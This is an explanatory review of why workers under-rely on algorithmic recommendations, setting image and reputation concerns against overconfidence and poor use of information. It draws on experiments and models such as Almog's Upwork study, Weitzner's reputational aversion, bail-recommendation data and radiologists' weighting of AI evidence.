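# Image concerns and under-reliance on algorithmic recommendations at work: how experiments separate reputation from bias and misplaced confidence

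## Under-reliance on algorithms and three ways to explain it

In many jobs, an algorithm makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. For example, software marks a chest X-ray as pneumonia and a radiologist signs the diagnosis, or a program scores job applicants and an HR officer decides whom to interview. People often overrule these recommendations even when the algorithm is more accurate than they are. Most explanations attribute this to flaws in how people think. A newer suggestion is that people worry about how following the algorithm makes them look.

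Suppose a radiologist knows that her software reads most scans better than she does. Her patients would do best if she followed it nearly every time, but her supervisor can look up how often she departs from it. If she hardly ever does, the supervisor may conclude that she uses a good tool well, or that she has stopped looking at the scans. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) gives this example along with an HR committee member who almost always sides with the hiring algorithm and a judge whose colleagues can see a low override rate. All three may do excellent work and still make a poor impression. Almog hired 450 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork to test whether worrying about that impression changes what people do.

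A worker's *AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the worker changes a first answer to match the recommendation. To measure it, researchers record the worker's answer before showing the recommendation. If the two agree, researchers can't tell whether the recommendation had any influence, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, so the informative cases are the *disagreements*, where the two differ. Almog's main measure divides the number of switches by the number of all cases, while Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide it by the number of disagreements. A worker who disagrees with the algorithm on 100 of 200 images and switches on 60 has a reliance of 30% on Almog's measure and 60% on theirs.

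### When low reliance is an error

Judging whether an AI reliance of 10% is good or bad requires comparing the algorithm's accuracy with the worker's. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, found that writers use the phrase "algorithm aversion" for a preference for human judgment when the algorithm does better, when nobody knows which does better, and even when the human does better. Sunstein and Gaffe call the preference an apparent mistake only in the first case. Filiz and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, collected definitions and found the same inconsistency. Some researchers speak of aversion only if the algorithm is recognizably the better option, while others do so whenever people disapprove of the algorithm.

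*Under-reliance* means keeping one's own answer when following the recommendation would be more accurate on average. *Over-reliance* means following the recommendation when one's own answer would be more accurate on average.

Many studies drop the words "on average". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers and found no agreed measure, but the usual definition goes case by case: accepting a wrong recommendation is over-reliance and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. The trouble is that the worker does not know, at the moment of choosing, which recommendations are wrong. An invented example shows how much this matters. A radiologist and her software disagree on 100 scans:

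| | Scans | Software right | Radiologist right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry | 60 | 48 | 6 | 6 |
| Clear | 40 | 16 | 20 | 4 |

She can tell a blurry scan from a clear one but has no other clue about whether she or the software is right. Her best policy is to follow the software on the blurry scans and trust herself on the clear ones, so that she gets 48 + 20 = 68 right. Judged case by case, she has over-relied 12 times (the blurry scans that the software got wrong) and under-relied 16 times, but nobody with her information could have avoided these errors.

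Guo and colleagues point out that this way of counting produces a contradiction in published results. Teams of a human and an AI often do better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow the AI too little. Yet when losses are counted case by case, most come from people accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that they follow it too much. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. People under-rely on the algorithm if they follow it less often than this benchmark and over-rely on it if they follow it more often.

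The benchmark also separates two problems that look alike in the final score. Imagine two colleagues of the radiologist facing the same 100 scans. Anna follows the software on only 30 of the blurry ones and gets about 47 right. Ben follows it on 60 scans, which is the right number, but picks them at random, and gets about 49 right. Write *R* for the best attainable score (68), *B* for the person's actual score, and *Rᵐ* for the best score anyone could reach while following the software exactly as often as that person does. Guo and colleagues then define

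- reliance loss = (*R* − *Rᵐ*) / Δ
- discrimination loss = (*Rᵐ* − *B*) / Δ

where Δ is what the best policy gains over simply always trusting the better party (here 68 − 64 = 4 scans). Anna's *Rᵐ* is 47, so her whole shortfall is reliance loss. Ben's is 68, so his is all discrimination loss. Telling Ben to trust the software more would miss his problem entirely.

This definition of under-reliance is based on accuracy, which the patient and the hospital want, but the radiologist may want other things too. If she keeps her own answer to protect her standing, she under-relies by this definition even if none of her beliefs are mistaken.

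### Three explanations and their remedies

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that giving professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their average performance. This result is consistent with several explanations, which fall into three groups.

People may under-rely on an algorithm because they misjudge its accuracy or their own. A radiologist who is right 70% of the time but thinks she is right 90% of the time will overrule software that is right 80% of the time, and feel justified. Researchers call the match between confidence and actual accuracy *calibration*. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2025) found in a controlled experiment that, among people of equal ability, AI help was worth more to those who judged their own ability accurately. The people who gained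 most had low ability and knew it. The remedy is to train people by showing them how often they and the algorithm are right. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?*, the publisher's summary of the experiment, draws much the same lesson.

People may also combine information badly, even with sound beliefs about who is more accurate overall. Suppose the radiologist knows that a patient had lung surgery last year and the software does not. She should depart from the software's recommendation on that scan but follow it on most others. In an experiment on predicting demand for 20 products, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tended to combine their own prediction with the algorithm's at a roughly fixed weight, whether or not they knew something it didn't. This raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.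 People can also make the opposite mistake and overlook how much information they and the algorithm share. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model this as "correlation neglect", with part of an AI's value coming from what it adds to what the person already knows. Better displays can help with such failures. When Balakrishnan and colleagues showed people which inputs the algorithm used, error fell by 25%.

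Another explanation is *image concerns*, which means that people care about what others will infer about them from their behaviour. A radiologist with this motive can be perfectly calibrated and combine the evidence flawlessly, yet keep her own answer on some scans because she does not want to look like someone who lets the machine do the work. Training will not change her behaviour, since she already knows what it would teach, and neither will a clearer screen. Changing who sees what might help, for instance by giving her supervisor a report that lists her accuracy but not how often she followed the software. Almog also suggests presenting reliance as a sign of adaptability.

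An employer that mistakes the cause of under-reliance can choose the wrong remedy. If a hospital's doctors are merely overconfident, hiding reliance figures from supervisors gives up some oversight for no benefit. The reliance rate alone cannot show which cause is at work, because any of these causes, or a mixture, can produce the same 10% rate.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

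The complaint that people ignore good algorithms is old. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and found that statistical methods outperformed human judges. Later researchers pooled 136 studies on health and behaviour and found an average advantage of 10% for statistical methods. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the resistance and proposed that it occurs because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

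In their first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officer, using application files to forecast how well real business students had done. The researchers used *random assignment*, meaning that chance alone decided which of four groups each person joined, so that apart from luck the groups differed only in what happened to them next. Three were *treatment groups*, which receive the experience under study. The first saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 applicants along with the true results, the second made 15 forecasts and saw how those turned out, and the third did both. The fourth, the *control group*, skipped this stage and served as the comparison. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

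The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in all five studies. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's when the task was about business students, and 90–97% more when it was about airline passengers. Even so, people who had seen the model forecast, and therefore make errors, bet on it less often than people who had not. Seeing the human's errors had no such effect on choices, although those errors were usually larger. The evidence is a little weaker for people who saw the model outperform the human. They also chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, but in one of the four studies with a comparison group, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

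Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported what looked like the opposite finding in *Algorithm appreciation*. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth) and let them revise. Everyone got the same number, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. They measured *weight on advice*, the distance a person moves divided by the distance between their first guess and the advice. Someone who starts at 143 and moves to 152 has covered 9 of 20 pounds, a weight on advice of 0.45. The average was 0.45 for advice labelled as algorithmic and 0.30 for advice labelled as human. The pattern held for song rankings and even for romantic attraction. The team also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected algorithm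 aversion.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model, or were indifferent, before they saw it make mistakes. People's preference also depends on the alternative. In another of Logg's experiments, 88% of people chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Experts were less receptive to advice. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and with algorithmic advice they forecast less accurately than laypeople did.

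People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told people that an algorithm had drawn on the guesses of 314 others. The accurate response was to abandon one's own guess and give the algorithm's advice a weight of 1. People gave it 0.34, which was more than the 0.24 they gave a single person's advice but far below 1.

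Later work mostly examines when each reaction occurs. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* finds that people rely more on algorithms as a task gets harder. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies. They found appreciation where AI seems more capable than people and the task needs no personal touch (*d* = 0.27), and aversion in all other cases (*d* = −0.50). *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals; 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium. However, coders who read the studies, not the participants, rated how capable AI seemed, as MIT Sloan describes. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which separately pooled 440 results on consumers, finds modest aversion on average (−0.21) and attributes part of it to how researchers run their studies.

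Being watched by others hardly figures in this research. Dietvorst's and Logg's participants could earn money for accuracy and had no manager to impress, so aversion can arise without image concerns. Likewise, appreciation of algorithms in private is weak evidence of what people do in front of a boss. In Sunstein and Gaffe's table of a dozen causes of aversion, the closest to image concerns is "herding and conformity".

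### Reading the experiments

Logg's 88% and 66% differ by 22 percentage points, but the relative drop is 25%, because 22 is a quarter of 88. In Almog's main result, AI reliance fell from 30.5% to 26.2% when an evaluator could see it, which is a drop of 4.3 percentage points, or about 14% in relative terms. Both figures are correct, but summaries tend to give the larger one.

The 4.3-point estimate has a *standard error* of 1.4 points, which is how much the estimate would typically vary if Almog repeated the experiment many times with new workers. A common rule of thumb puts the true effect within two standard errors of the estimate, here between 1.5 and 7.1 points. Researchers call the effect *statistically significant* because that range excludes zero. The standard error measures only chance variation, so a comparison with a flawed design can still have a very small one.

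Random assignment works in any setting, but the setting affects what people have at stake. In a *laboratory experiment*, participants come to the researchers, who control nearly everything. In an *online experiment*, they do the task on their own computers for a small fee. This makes large samples cheap, but attention can be poor. In one online study, Dietvorst and colleagues turned away 217 people who failed a check that they were reading the instructions, which left 1,036. In a *field experiment*, people do real work in their usual surroundings. Almog's freelancers took a paid job of a kind they often did, on a platform where they had public work histories, and had a chance of being rehired at double the pay. Such realism is useful for most questions about advice-taking, but it is close to essential for studying image concerns, because an anonymous participant who will never hear from the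 experimenter again has very little image to protect.

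## Working out what an image motive would predict

If workers care how relying on AI makes them look, they should follow fewer recommendations when an evaluator can see whether they do. A simple model can also predict which recommendations they will stop following, how much accuracy they will lose, and on which answers. Almog builds such a model around the decision whether to keep a first answer or switch to the recommendation.

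### A worker with a cutoff

Suppose the radiologist thinks a scan shows pneumonia and the software disagrees. Her confidence, *p*, is the probability that her first answer is right, and κ (kappa) is the probability that the recommendation is right. If her supervisor scores only her accuracy, she should switch whenever *p* is at most κ. If the software is right 80% of the time, she should switch when she is 75% sure of her answer and keep it when she is 85% sure.

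Now suppose that the supervisor also sees her AI reliance and marks her down for it. One more switch raises her expected number of right answers by κ − *p*, but it also adds one to her count of switches. If her score rises by *A* for each right answer and falls by *B* for each switch, then switching changes the score by

*A*(κ − *p*) − *B*

This is positive as long as *p* is below κ − *B*/*A*. The ratio *B*/*A* is the *reliance penalty*, λ (lambda), and κ − λ is her new *cutoff*. Almog's definition covers any score *S* that varies smoothly with accuracy *a* and reliance *r*:

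λ = −(∂*S*/∂*r*) / (∂*S*/∂*a*)

λ is the number of points lost for a little more reliance, divided by the number gained for a little more accuracy. If a supervisor gives 1 point for each right answer and deducts 0.1 for each switch, λ is 0.1, and ten extra switches lower the score as much as one extra error. If she gave 10 points and deducted 1, λ would be the same. If she admired reliance and gave points for it, λ would be negative.

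The worker acts on the score she expects, so if she wrongly believes that her supervisor dislikes reliance on the algorithm, she will under-rely on it just as much as if the belief were true.

The penalty also affects which recommendations she rejects. Each switch carries the same penalty *B*, but improves accuracy most where she is least confident. However many switches she makes, she does best to make them on the scans where her confidence is lowest. The penalty therefore leads her to reject recommendations on scans where her confidence lies between κ − λ and κ. She knows that following them would be more accurate, but the gain is too small to make up for the penalty.

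### A numerical case and the predictions

Suppose a radiologist and her software disagree on 100 scans. She is 55% sure of her answer on 20 of them, and 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% sure on four more groups of 20. Her confidence matches how often she is right, and the software is right 80% of the time in every group.

| λ | Cutoff | Switches | Right out of 100 | Right when switching | Right when not switching |
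|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 20 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 40 | 83 | 80% | 85% |
| 0 | 80% | 60 | 84 | 80% | 90% |
| −0.1 | 90% | 80 | 83 | 80% | 95% |
| −0.2 | 100% | 100 | 80 | 80% | (none) |

The row for λ = 0 describes a worker whose reliance nobody sees, or whose evaluator doesn't care about it. Compared with that row, a worker who expects a penalty should show the following:

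- AI reliance is lower.
- Accuracy is lower.
- Accuracy when switching is unchanged, because it always equals κ.
- Accuracy when not switching is lower, because she now keeps some middling answers that she would otherwise have given up.

A worker who expects a reward for reliance should switch more often and be more accurate when she doesn't, since she keeps only the answers she is most sure of. But her overall accuracy falls. At λ = −0.1, for example, she also switches on the scans where she was 85% sure, replacing those answers with ones that are right only 80% of the time.

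The general argument takes one step. Raise the cutoff slightly from some level τ (tau). The extra switches all come from cases where her confidence is about τ, so each one changes her expected accuracy by κ − τ. That is a gain while τ is below κ and a loss once τ is above it. If one plots accuracy against reliance, the curve is a hill with its top at τ = κ, and any weight on reliance, positive or negative, moves the worker off the top. Almog writes the same thing as

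*r* = *D* · *F*(τ)

*a* = θ + *D* · ∫ (κ − *p*) *f*(*p*) d*p*, with the integral running from the lowest possible confidence up to τ

Here θ (theta) is the worker's accuracy without help, *D* is the share of cases with a disagreement, *f* is the distribution of confidence in those cases, and *F*(τ) is the share of them in which confidence is at or below the cutoff. (The November 2025 version of the paper had a different accuracy formula, which Almog has since replaced.)

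Accuracy changes little when reliance falls slightly below the level that maximizes it. In the table, a penalty of 0.1 removes a third of the switches but only one right answer in 100. Doubling the penalty removes another 20 switches and three more right answers. For small penalties, the loss in accuracy grows roughly with the square of λ, while reliance falls in proportion to λ. A study could therefore find a clear drop in reliance and no detectable drop in accuracy without ruling out the image explanation. Penalties can be larger, though, and the estimate was about 0.36 when Almog later had workers score one another.

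### What the model leaves out

The prediction that accuracy when switching stays the same depends on κ being the same in every case. Suppose instead that scans that are hard for the radiologist are also hard for the software. A penalty makes her stop switching on scans of middling difficulty, where the software does fairly well, so she switches only on the hardest ones. Her accuracy when switching would then fall, even though she still follows the model's rule exactly.

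Almog also assumes that the worker treats the algorithm as a black box and does not revise *p* when it disagrees with her. A fully rational worker would. Suppose she is 70% sure, the software is right 80% of the time, there are only two possible answers, and her errors are independent of the software's. In 24% of such cases the software is right and she is wrong, and in 14% she is right and the software is wrong, so they disagree in 38%. Once she sees a disagreement, she should put her own chance of being right at 14/38, or 37%, and the software's at 63%. The accuracy-maximizing rule is still to switch when *p* is at most κ, but switching now gains her 26 percentage points of accuracy instead of 10. A penalty of 0.2 would stop her from switching in Almog's model, but not if she reasoned this way. The direction of the predictions stays the same, but any estimate of λ from behaviour depends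 on how the worker reasons.

The more serious problem is that overconfidence can produce exactly the same behavior. A radiologist who doesn't care about her image but overestimates her accuracy by ten percentage points will switch only when her true chance of being right is below κ − 0.1. Her row of the table would be identical to that of a well-calibrated colleague with λ = 0.1. The two would respond differently to visibility, because the image penalty applies only if the evaluator can see reliance, while being watched gives an overconfident worker no reason to become more overconfident.

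### Why a rational manager might mark reliance down

Almog's model takes λ as given. Workers might expect a penalty because they think evaluators are prejudiced against AI use. But Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, shows that a penalty can arise even if nobody is prejudiced or mistaken.

In Weitzner's model, a worker forecasts which of two equally likely outcomes will happen, such as whether a firm's cash flow will rise or fall. The worker is equally likely to be high-skill or low-skill and knows which, but the manager does not. The worker also gets a private *signal*, or hunch, about the outcome. A low-skill worker's hunch is right with probability *L*, a high-skill worker's with probability *H*, and the algorithm is right with probability α (alpha). The algorithm is more accurate than the low-skill worker and less accurate than the high-skill one, so *L* < α < *H*.

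The worker and the manager both see the algorithm's prediction. The worker then announces a forecast, the outcome occurs, and the manager updates the probability that the worker is high-skill. The worker cares only about making that probability as high as possible. Weitzner looks for an *equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour in which the manager's beliefs are correct and no worker could gain by acting differently.

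Suppose a low-skill worker's hunches are right 60% of the time, a high-skill worker's 90% of the time, and an algorithm's forecasts 80% of the time. The manager doesn't know which type a worker is and initially considers both equally likely. Without the algorithm, both types would report their hunches honestly, because being right would be the best way to impress the manager. The manager would put the chance of high skill at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60% after a right forecast and at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20% after a wrong one.

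The firm would like the 60% worker to follow the algorithm and the 90% worker to ignore it, which would make them right 85% of the time on average. But this cannot be an equilibrium. If only the 90% worker ever contradicts the algorithm, anyone who contradicts it must be the 90% worker, even if their forecast turns out wrong. The 60% worker could get a perfect reputation just by disagreeing, while following the algorithm would give them a reputation of at most 0.9/1.9 = 47%. Everyone would start to contradict the algorithm, and doing so would no longer distinguish the 90% worker from the 60% worker.

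The opposite pattern, in which the 60% worker never follows the algorithm, also fails. The manager would then learn nothing from a disagreement and would judge workers only on whether they were right. When the algorithm and the 60% worker disagree, the algorithm is right 73% of the time, so the worker would do better to follow it.

So the 60% worker must do some of each. Weitzner proves that there is exactly one equilibrium in which being right always improves the manager's opinion. In it, the high-skill worker always reports the hunch, and the low-skill worker follows the algorithm in a fraction γ (gamma) of disagreements. The manager's beliefs are then as follows:

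| What the manager sees | Probability of high skill | With 60%, 80% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the algorithm, right | *H* / (*H* + (1 − γ)*L*) | 73% |
| Contradicts the algorithm, wrong | (1 − *H*) / ((1 − *H*) + (1 − γ)(1 − *L*)) | 31% |
| Matches the algorithm, right | *H* / (*H* + *L* + γ(1 − *L*)) | 54% |
| Matches the algorithm, wrong | (1 − *H*) / ((1 − *H*) + (1 − *L*) + γ*L*) | 13% |

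γ must make the low-skill worker indifferent between following and contradicting the algorithm, since otherwise the worker would always pick the better option. This worker's hunch is right 60% of the time overall, but only 0.12/0.44 = 27% of the time when it disagrees with the algorithm. Contradicting the algorithm therefore gives an expected reputation of 0.27 × 73% + 0.73 × 31%, and following it gives 0.73 × 54% + 0.27 × 13%. Both are about 42.5% when γ = 0.446.

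The manager thinks better of workers who contradicted the algorithm than of those who followed it, both among workers who were right (73% against 54%) and among those who were wrong (31% against 13%). The manager is correct to apply this reliance penalty, because workers who contradict the algorithm are more skilled on average.

The image motive lowers the firm's accuracy. The worker who is right 60% of the time unaided follows the algorithm in only about 45% of disagreements and ends up right 69% of the time, whereas always following it would give 80%. Average accuracy across both types of worker is 79.5%, slightly below the 80% the algorithm would achieve alone.

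Weitzner's own example is more extreme. With a 55% worker, a 60% algorithm and a 62% worker, γ is 0.0148, so the low-skill worker follows the algorithm in about 1.5% of disagreements. Average accuracy is 58.5%, which is below the algorithm's 60% and almost exactly what the workers would have achieved without it. The reason is that a 55% worker who disagrees with a 60% algorithm is still right 45% of the time. Contradicting it is nearly a coin toss, so the worker has little to lose. The example proves that a human with an algorithm can do worse than the algorithm alone for purely reputational reasons, but the 1.5% comes from choosing three accuracies within seven points of one another. (Weitzner's formal statement of this result prints its condition the wrong way round. It can happen only if the algorithm is more accurate than the average worker.)

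The model also implies that less accurate algorithms meet more resistance than they should. If the algorithm in the 60% and 90% example is right 70% of the time instead of 80%, the low-skill worker follows it in about 22% of disagreements instead of 45%, even though following is still more likely to be right in every disagreement. Weitzner gives two reasons. Overriding a weaker algorithm is less likely to end in an error, and high-skill workers disagree with it more often, which is supposed to make overriding a better signal of skill. The equations include only the first reason, because the algorithm's accuracy affects only the worker's chance of being right and does not appear in the formulas for the manager's four beliefs.

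### Does this explanation fit the Upwork task?

Weitzner's argument only works if some workers are more accurate than the algorithm. In Almog's experiment, the AI was right 85% of the time, and no worker was more accurate than that when working alone. If everyone is worse than the algorithm and everyone knows it, contradicting it is no longer a sign of a superior forecaster.

The argument still partly holds, because low reliance can be a sign of ability even though no worker was more accurate than the AI overall. Workers knew the AI's accuracy but not one another's, so they may have thought that some people beat it. The AI also failed on some images that people find easy. A worker who is better at judging images will be confident more often and will switch to the AI's answer less often, even when using the confidence cutoff that maximizes accuracy.

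But the evaluator on Upwork also saw each worker's final accuracy, and was supposed to predict accuracy on the same AI-assisted task. Reliance could improve that prediction only to the extent that accuracy was a noisy measure. It was somewhat noisy, since over 50 images, luck alone typically moves the score of a worker who is right 80% of the time by about 6 percentage points. A penalty for reliance could therefore be rational, but this doesn't show that the penalty workers feared was rational. An advantage of Almog's model here is that it doesn't depend on where λ comes from.

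The models also differ in what the evaluator sees. Weitzner's manager sees every forecast next to the algorithm's prediction, but not the worker's initial judgment, so a worker who independently agrees with the algorithm looks the same as one who switched to match it. The Upwork evaluator saw only totals, but the reliance total counted actual switches. Weitzner also says the decisions must be important and fairly rare, since otherwise the firm soon learns how good the worker is and the distortion becomes small. Forecasting a company's cash flow fits these conditions better than labelling 50 images.

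In Weitzner's model, accuracy falls because the manager can see the algorithm's prediction. If only the worker could see it, the 60% worker would always follow it, because accuracy would be the only way left to impress the manager. Average accuracy in this example would then be 85%, 5.5 percentage points higher than when the manager sees the prediction too. The high-skill worker behaves the same either way, so the whole loss comes from the low-skill worker. Almog's model also predicts a loss when the manager can see the prediction, but there it comes from anyone whose confidence falls between κ − λ and κ.

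### Experts who avoid the test

Reputation can also distort the behaviour of the most able. *Conspicuous by Its Absence* (Dai and Singh, 2020) models a doctor who can diagnose a patient from judgment alone or order a test, which may be conventional or an AI tool. The test always reveals the truth, but at some cost to the patient. The doctor cares about the patient and also about what colleagues think, because colleagues refer patients to doctors they believe are good. In the model, colleagues judge the doctor by whether the test was used, not by whether the diagnosis proved right.

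In an invented example, half of the patients are ill, a wrong diagnosis costs the patient 100, and the test costs 5. Without the test, an able doctor is right 90% of the time and a less able one 60%. Skipping the test therefore costs the able doctor's patient 10 on average and the less able doctor's patient 40, so both doctors should use it in their patients' interest. If a reputation for ability is worth *R* to the doctor, in the same units, the able doctor gains by skipping the test when *R* is above 5, and the less able doctor still prefers to use it when *R* is below 35. Between those values, skipping the test is a believable sign of ability, and able doctors skip it even though their patients would be better off with it.

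Outside that range, able doctors do not set themselves apart by skipping the test. If *R* is below 5, a better reputation is not worth the harm to the patient. If it is above 35, less able doctors skip the test too. Dai and Singh prove more generally that reputation leads able doctors to test too little only when its value is intermediate. Making doctors care more about patients amounts to lowering *R*. Oddly, if this takes *R* from 40 to 30, able doctors can once again stand out by skipping the test. Patients may also be better off with the less able doctor. In this example, they lose 5 with that doctor and 10 with the able one.

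There is little evidence that real doctors do this. Dai and Singh cite a medical expert they interviewed, who had seen senior doctors skip tests required by protocol when junior doctors were shadowing them. But their model's prediction is easy to compare with Weitzner's. Hiding the use of the tool should mostly change the behaviour of the best experts if reputation works as Dai and Singh describe, or of the weaker ones if it works as Weitzner describes.

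More recent work looks at how AI affects signals of ability in general. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) estimates a model of job applications in which able workers need less effort than others to write a good application. Employers could therefore infer ability from careful writing, and they were willing to pay a lot for applicants who wrote carefully. Language models let anyone write well, so employers can no longer make this inference. The model doesn't treat AI use itself as a signal, but it suggests another reason why an evaluator might discount assisted work: a good result is weaker evidence of the person's ability. The mechanism differs from Weitzner's because it relies on careful applications having once taken effort, whereas contradicting an algorithm takes no effort in itself.

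### When following the algorithm protects a reputation

So far, concern for reputation has led people to rely less on the algorithm, but it can also lead them to rely on it more. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) shows how, using a model of career concerns that is not about AI. An adviser chooses between safe advice, which reveals nothing about ability and so leaves the adviser's reputation unchanged, and risky advice, which will visibly succeed or fail. Giving risky advice lowers the expected reputation of an adviser who is only just confident enough to give it, so advisers withhold some risky advice that would have been worthwhile.

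Whether this applies to algorithms depends on what evaluators infer when a worker follows one. If they infer nothing, following the algorithm is safer for the worker's reputation than overriding it, so workers who worry about their careers will follow it too often. If they take following as a sign of low skill, as the manager in Weitzner's model does, following also puts the worker's reputation at risk.

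In some jobs, following a recommendation protects the decision-maker. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied judges in Kentucky who decide whether an arrested person must post money to leave jail before trial. An algorithm already rated each defendant's risk of being rearrested or missing court as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate, but the ratings stayed the same.

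In Albright's model, judges want to avoid public blame. A judge who releases someone without money bail has made a visible mistake if that person is then rearrested. A judge who demands money may keep someone in jail needlessly, but nobody can tell. Suppose that the judge counts a visible mistake as a loss of 5 and keeping someone in jail as a loss of 1, and that half of those who must post money stay in jail. Demanding money then brings an average loss of 0.5, so the judge will demand it from anyone whose risk of rearrest is above 10%. If the judge can say that the law recommended release, the loss from a visible mistake may be only 2.5. The threshold then rises to 20%, and the judge becomes more lenient without learning anything new about the defendant.

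If recommendations matter only because they convey information, the law should have changed nothing for judges who already had the ratings. But lenient decisions rose by about 50% in low-risk and moderate-risk cases, compared with high-risk cases, for which the law recommended nothing. Part of this increase arose because the law also required judges to consider the ratings, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases leaves a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions due to the recommendation itself, in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

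The result shows that recommendations influence judges beyond the information they provide, but it is weaker evidence that fear of blame explains this influence. Albright wrote of "reputational cover" in the 2024 version of the paper and of reduced liability in the 2025 version, but in both described the results only as "consistent with" that explanation. Judges may also have deferred to the legislature, or preferred not to give the short reason the law required for overriding a recommendation.

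In the cutoff model, this kind of cover makes λ negative. Such cover requires an audience that looks at individual mistakes and asks who was to blame. The same radiologist may face a supervisor who thinks less of her for following the software and a malpractice lawyer who asks why she overrode it on a particular scan. The Upwork evaluator saw only each worker's totals, so following the AI could not excuse any single error.

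## Listing the rival causes: misplaced confidence and poor use of information

A worker can under-rely on an algorithm without any image motive if she overestimates *p*, the chance that her own answer is right, or underestimates κ, the chance that the algorithm is right. Even if her estimates of both are roughly right, she may under-rely because she combines her own evidence with the algorithm's incorrectly. A study has to account for these errors before attributing under-reliance to image concerns.

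### Why override data cannot separate the causes

Suppose a worker is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of image and the algorithm is right 85% of the time, yet she keeps her own answers. If she cares only about accuracy and knows the algorithm's record, she must believe that she is right more than 85% of the time, so she is overconfident by more than 15 percentage points. She may also know her own accuracy but think that the algorithm is right less than 70% of the time. If she judges both accuracy rates correctly, she must expect a reliance penalty λ of more than 0.15.

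A mixture would do as well. Write *e* for the amount by which she overrates herself and *u* for the amount by which she underrates the algorithm. She switches when *p* + *e* ≤ κ − *u* − λ, which is the same as

*p* ≤ κ − (*e* + *u* + λ)

Someone who knows how often she was right and which recommendations she rejected can work out the sum in brackets at best, but not its parts. Here are four workers with the same 85% algorithm:

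| Worker | *e* | *u* | λ | Cutoff now | If she learns her own accuracy | If she learns the algorithm's accuracy | If nobody can see her reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 65% | 85% | 65% | 65% |
| Distrustful | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 65% | 65% | 85% | 65% |
| Worried about image | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 65% | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| Some of each | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 65% | 75% | 70% | 70% |

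All four reject the recommendation on the images where they are right 70% of the time. They switch their answers on the same images, get the same number right, and differ only in what would change their behaviour, so no amount of data from their normal work would distinguish them.

The two 15-point figures match only because the worker in Almog's model doesn't revise *p* after a disagreement. If she did, with two possible answers and independent errors as before, she would put her own chance of being right at 29% and the algorithm's at 71%. She would then have to expect a penalty of more than 0.42 to keep her answer, but overconfidence of just over 15 points would still be enough. For her, overconfidence is the explanation that requires the smaller assumption. Override data also don't show whether she revises *p*.

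### Radiologists who saw the same scan as the AI

Agarwal and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking for probabilities as well as decisions. In the August 2026 version of their paper, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past cases and stated how likely each patient was to have various conditions. Sometimes they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average judgment of five chest specialists.

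The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make the estimates more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%. The AI's predictions had no average benefit because radiologists did better with them when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero, but worse when it gave an intermediate probability.

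To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a *Bayesian benchmark*, meaning the conclusion of someone who weighs all the evidence correctly. They used the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI. Their formula works with *odds*, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so that a 25% probability is odds of 1/3:

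log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. The benchmark weights on the AI's evidence (*b*) and the radiologists' own evidence (*d*) are both 1. The estimated weights were 0.26 and 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own.

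For example, suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 25% chance of pneumonia, and the AI's prediction is nine times as likely if the patient has pneumonia as if the patient doesn't. If the two sources are independent, her odds should rise from 1/3 to 3, a probability of 75%. With the estimated weights, she reaches only 40% and still thinks the patient probably doesn't have it.

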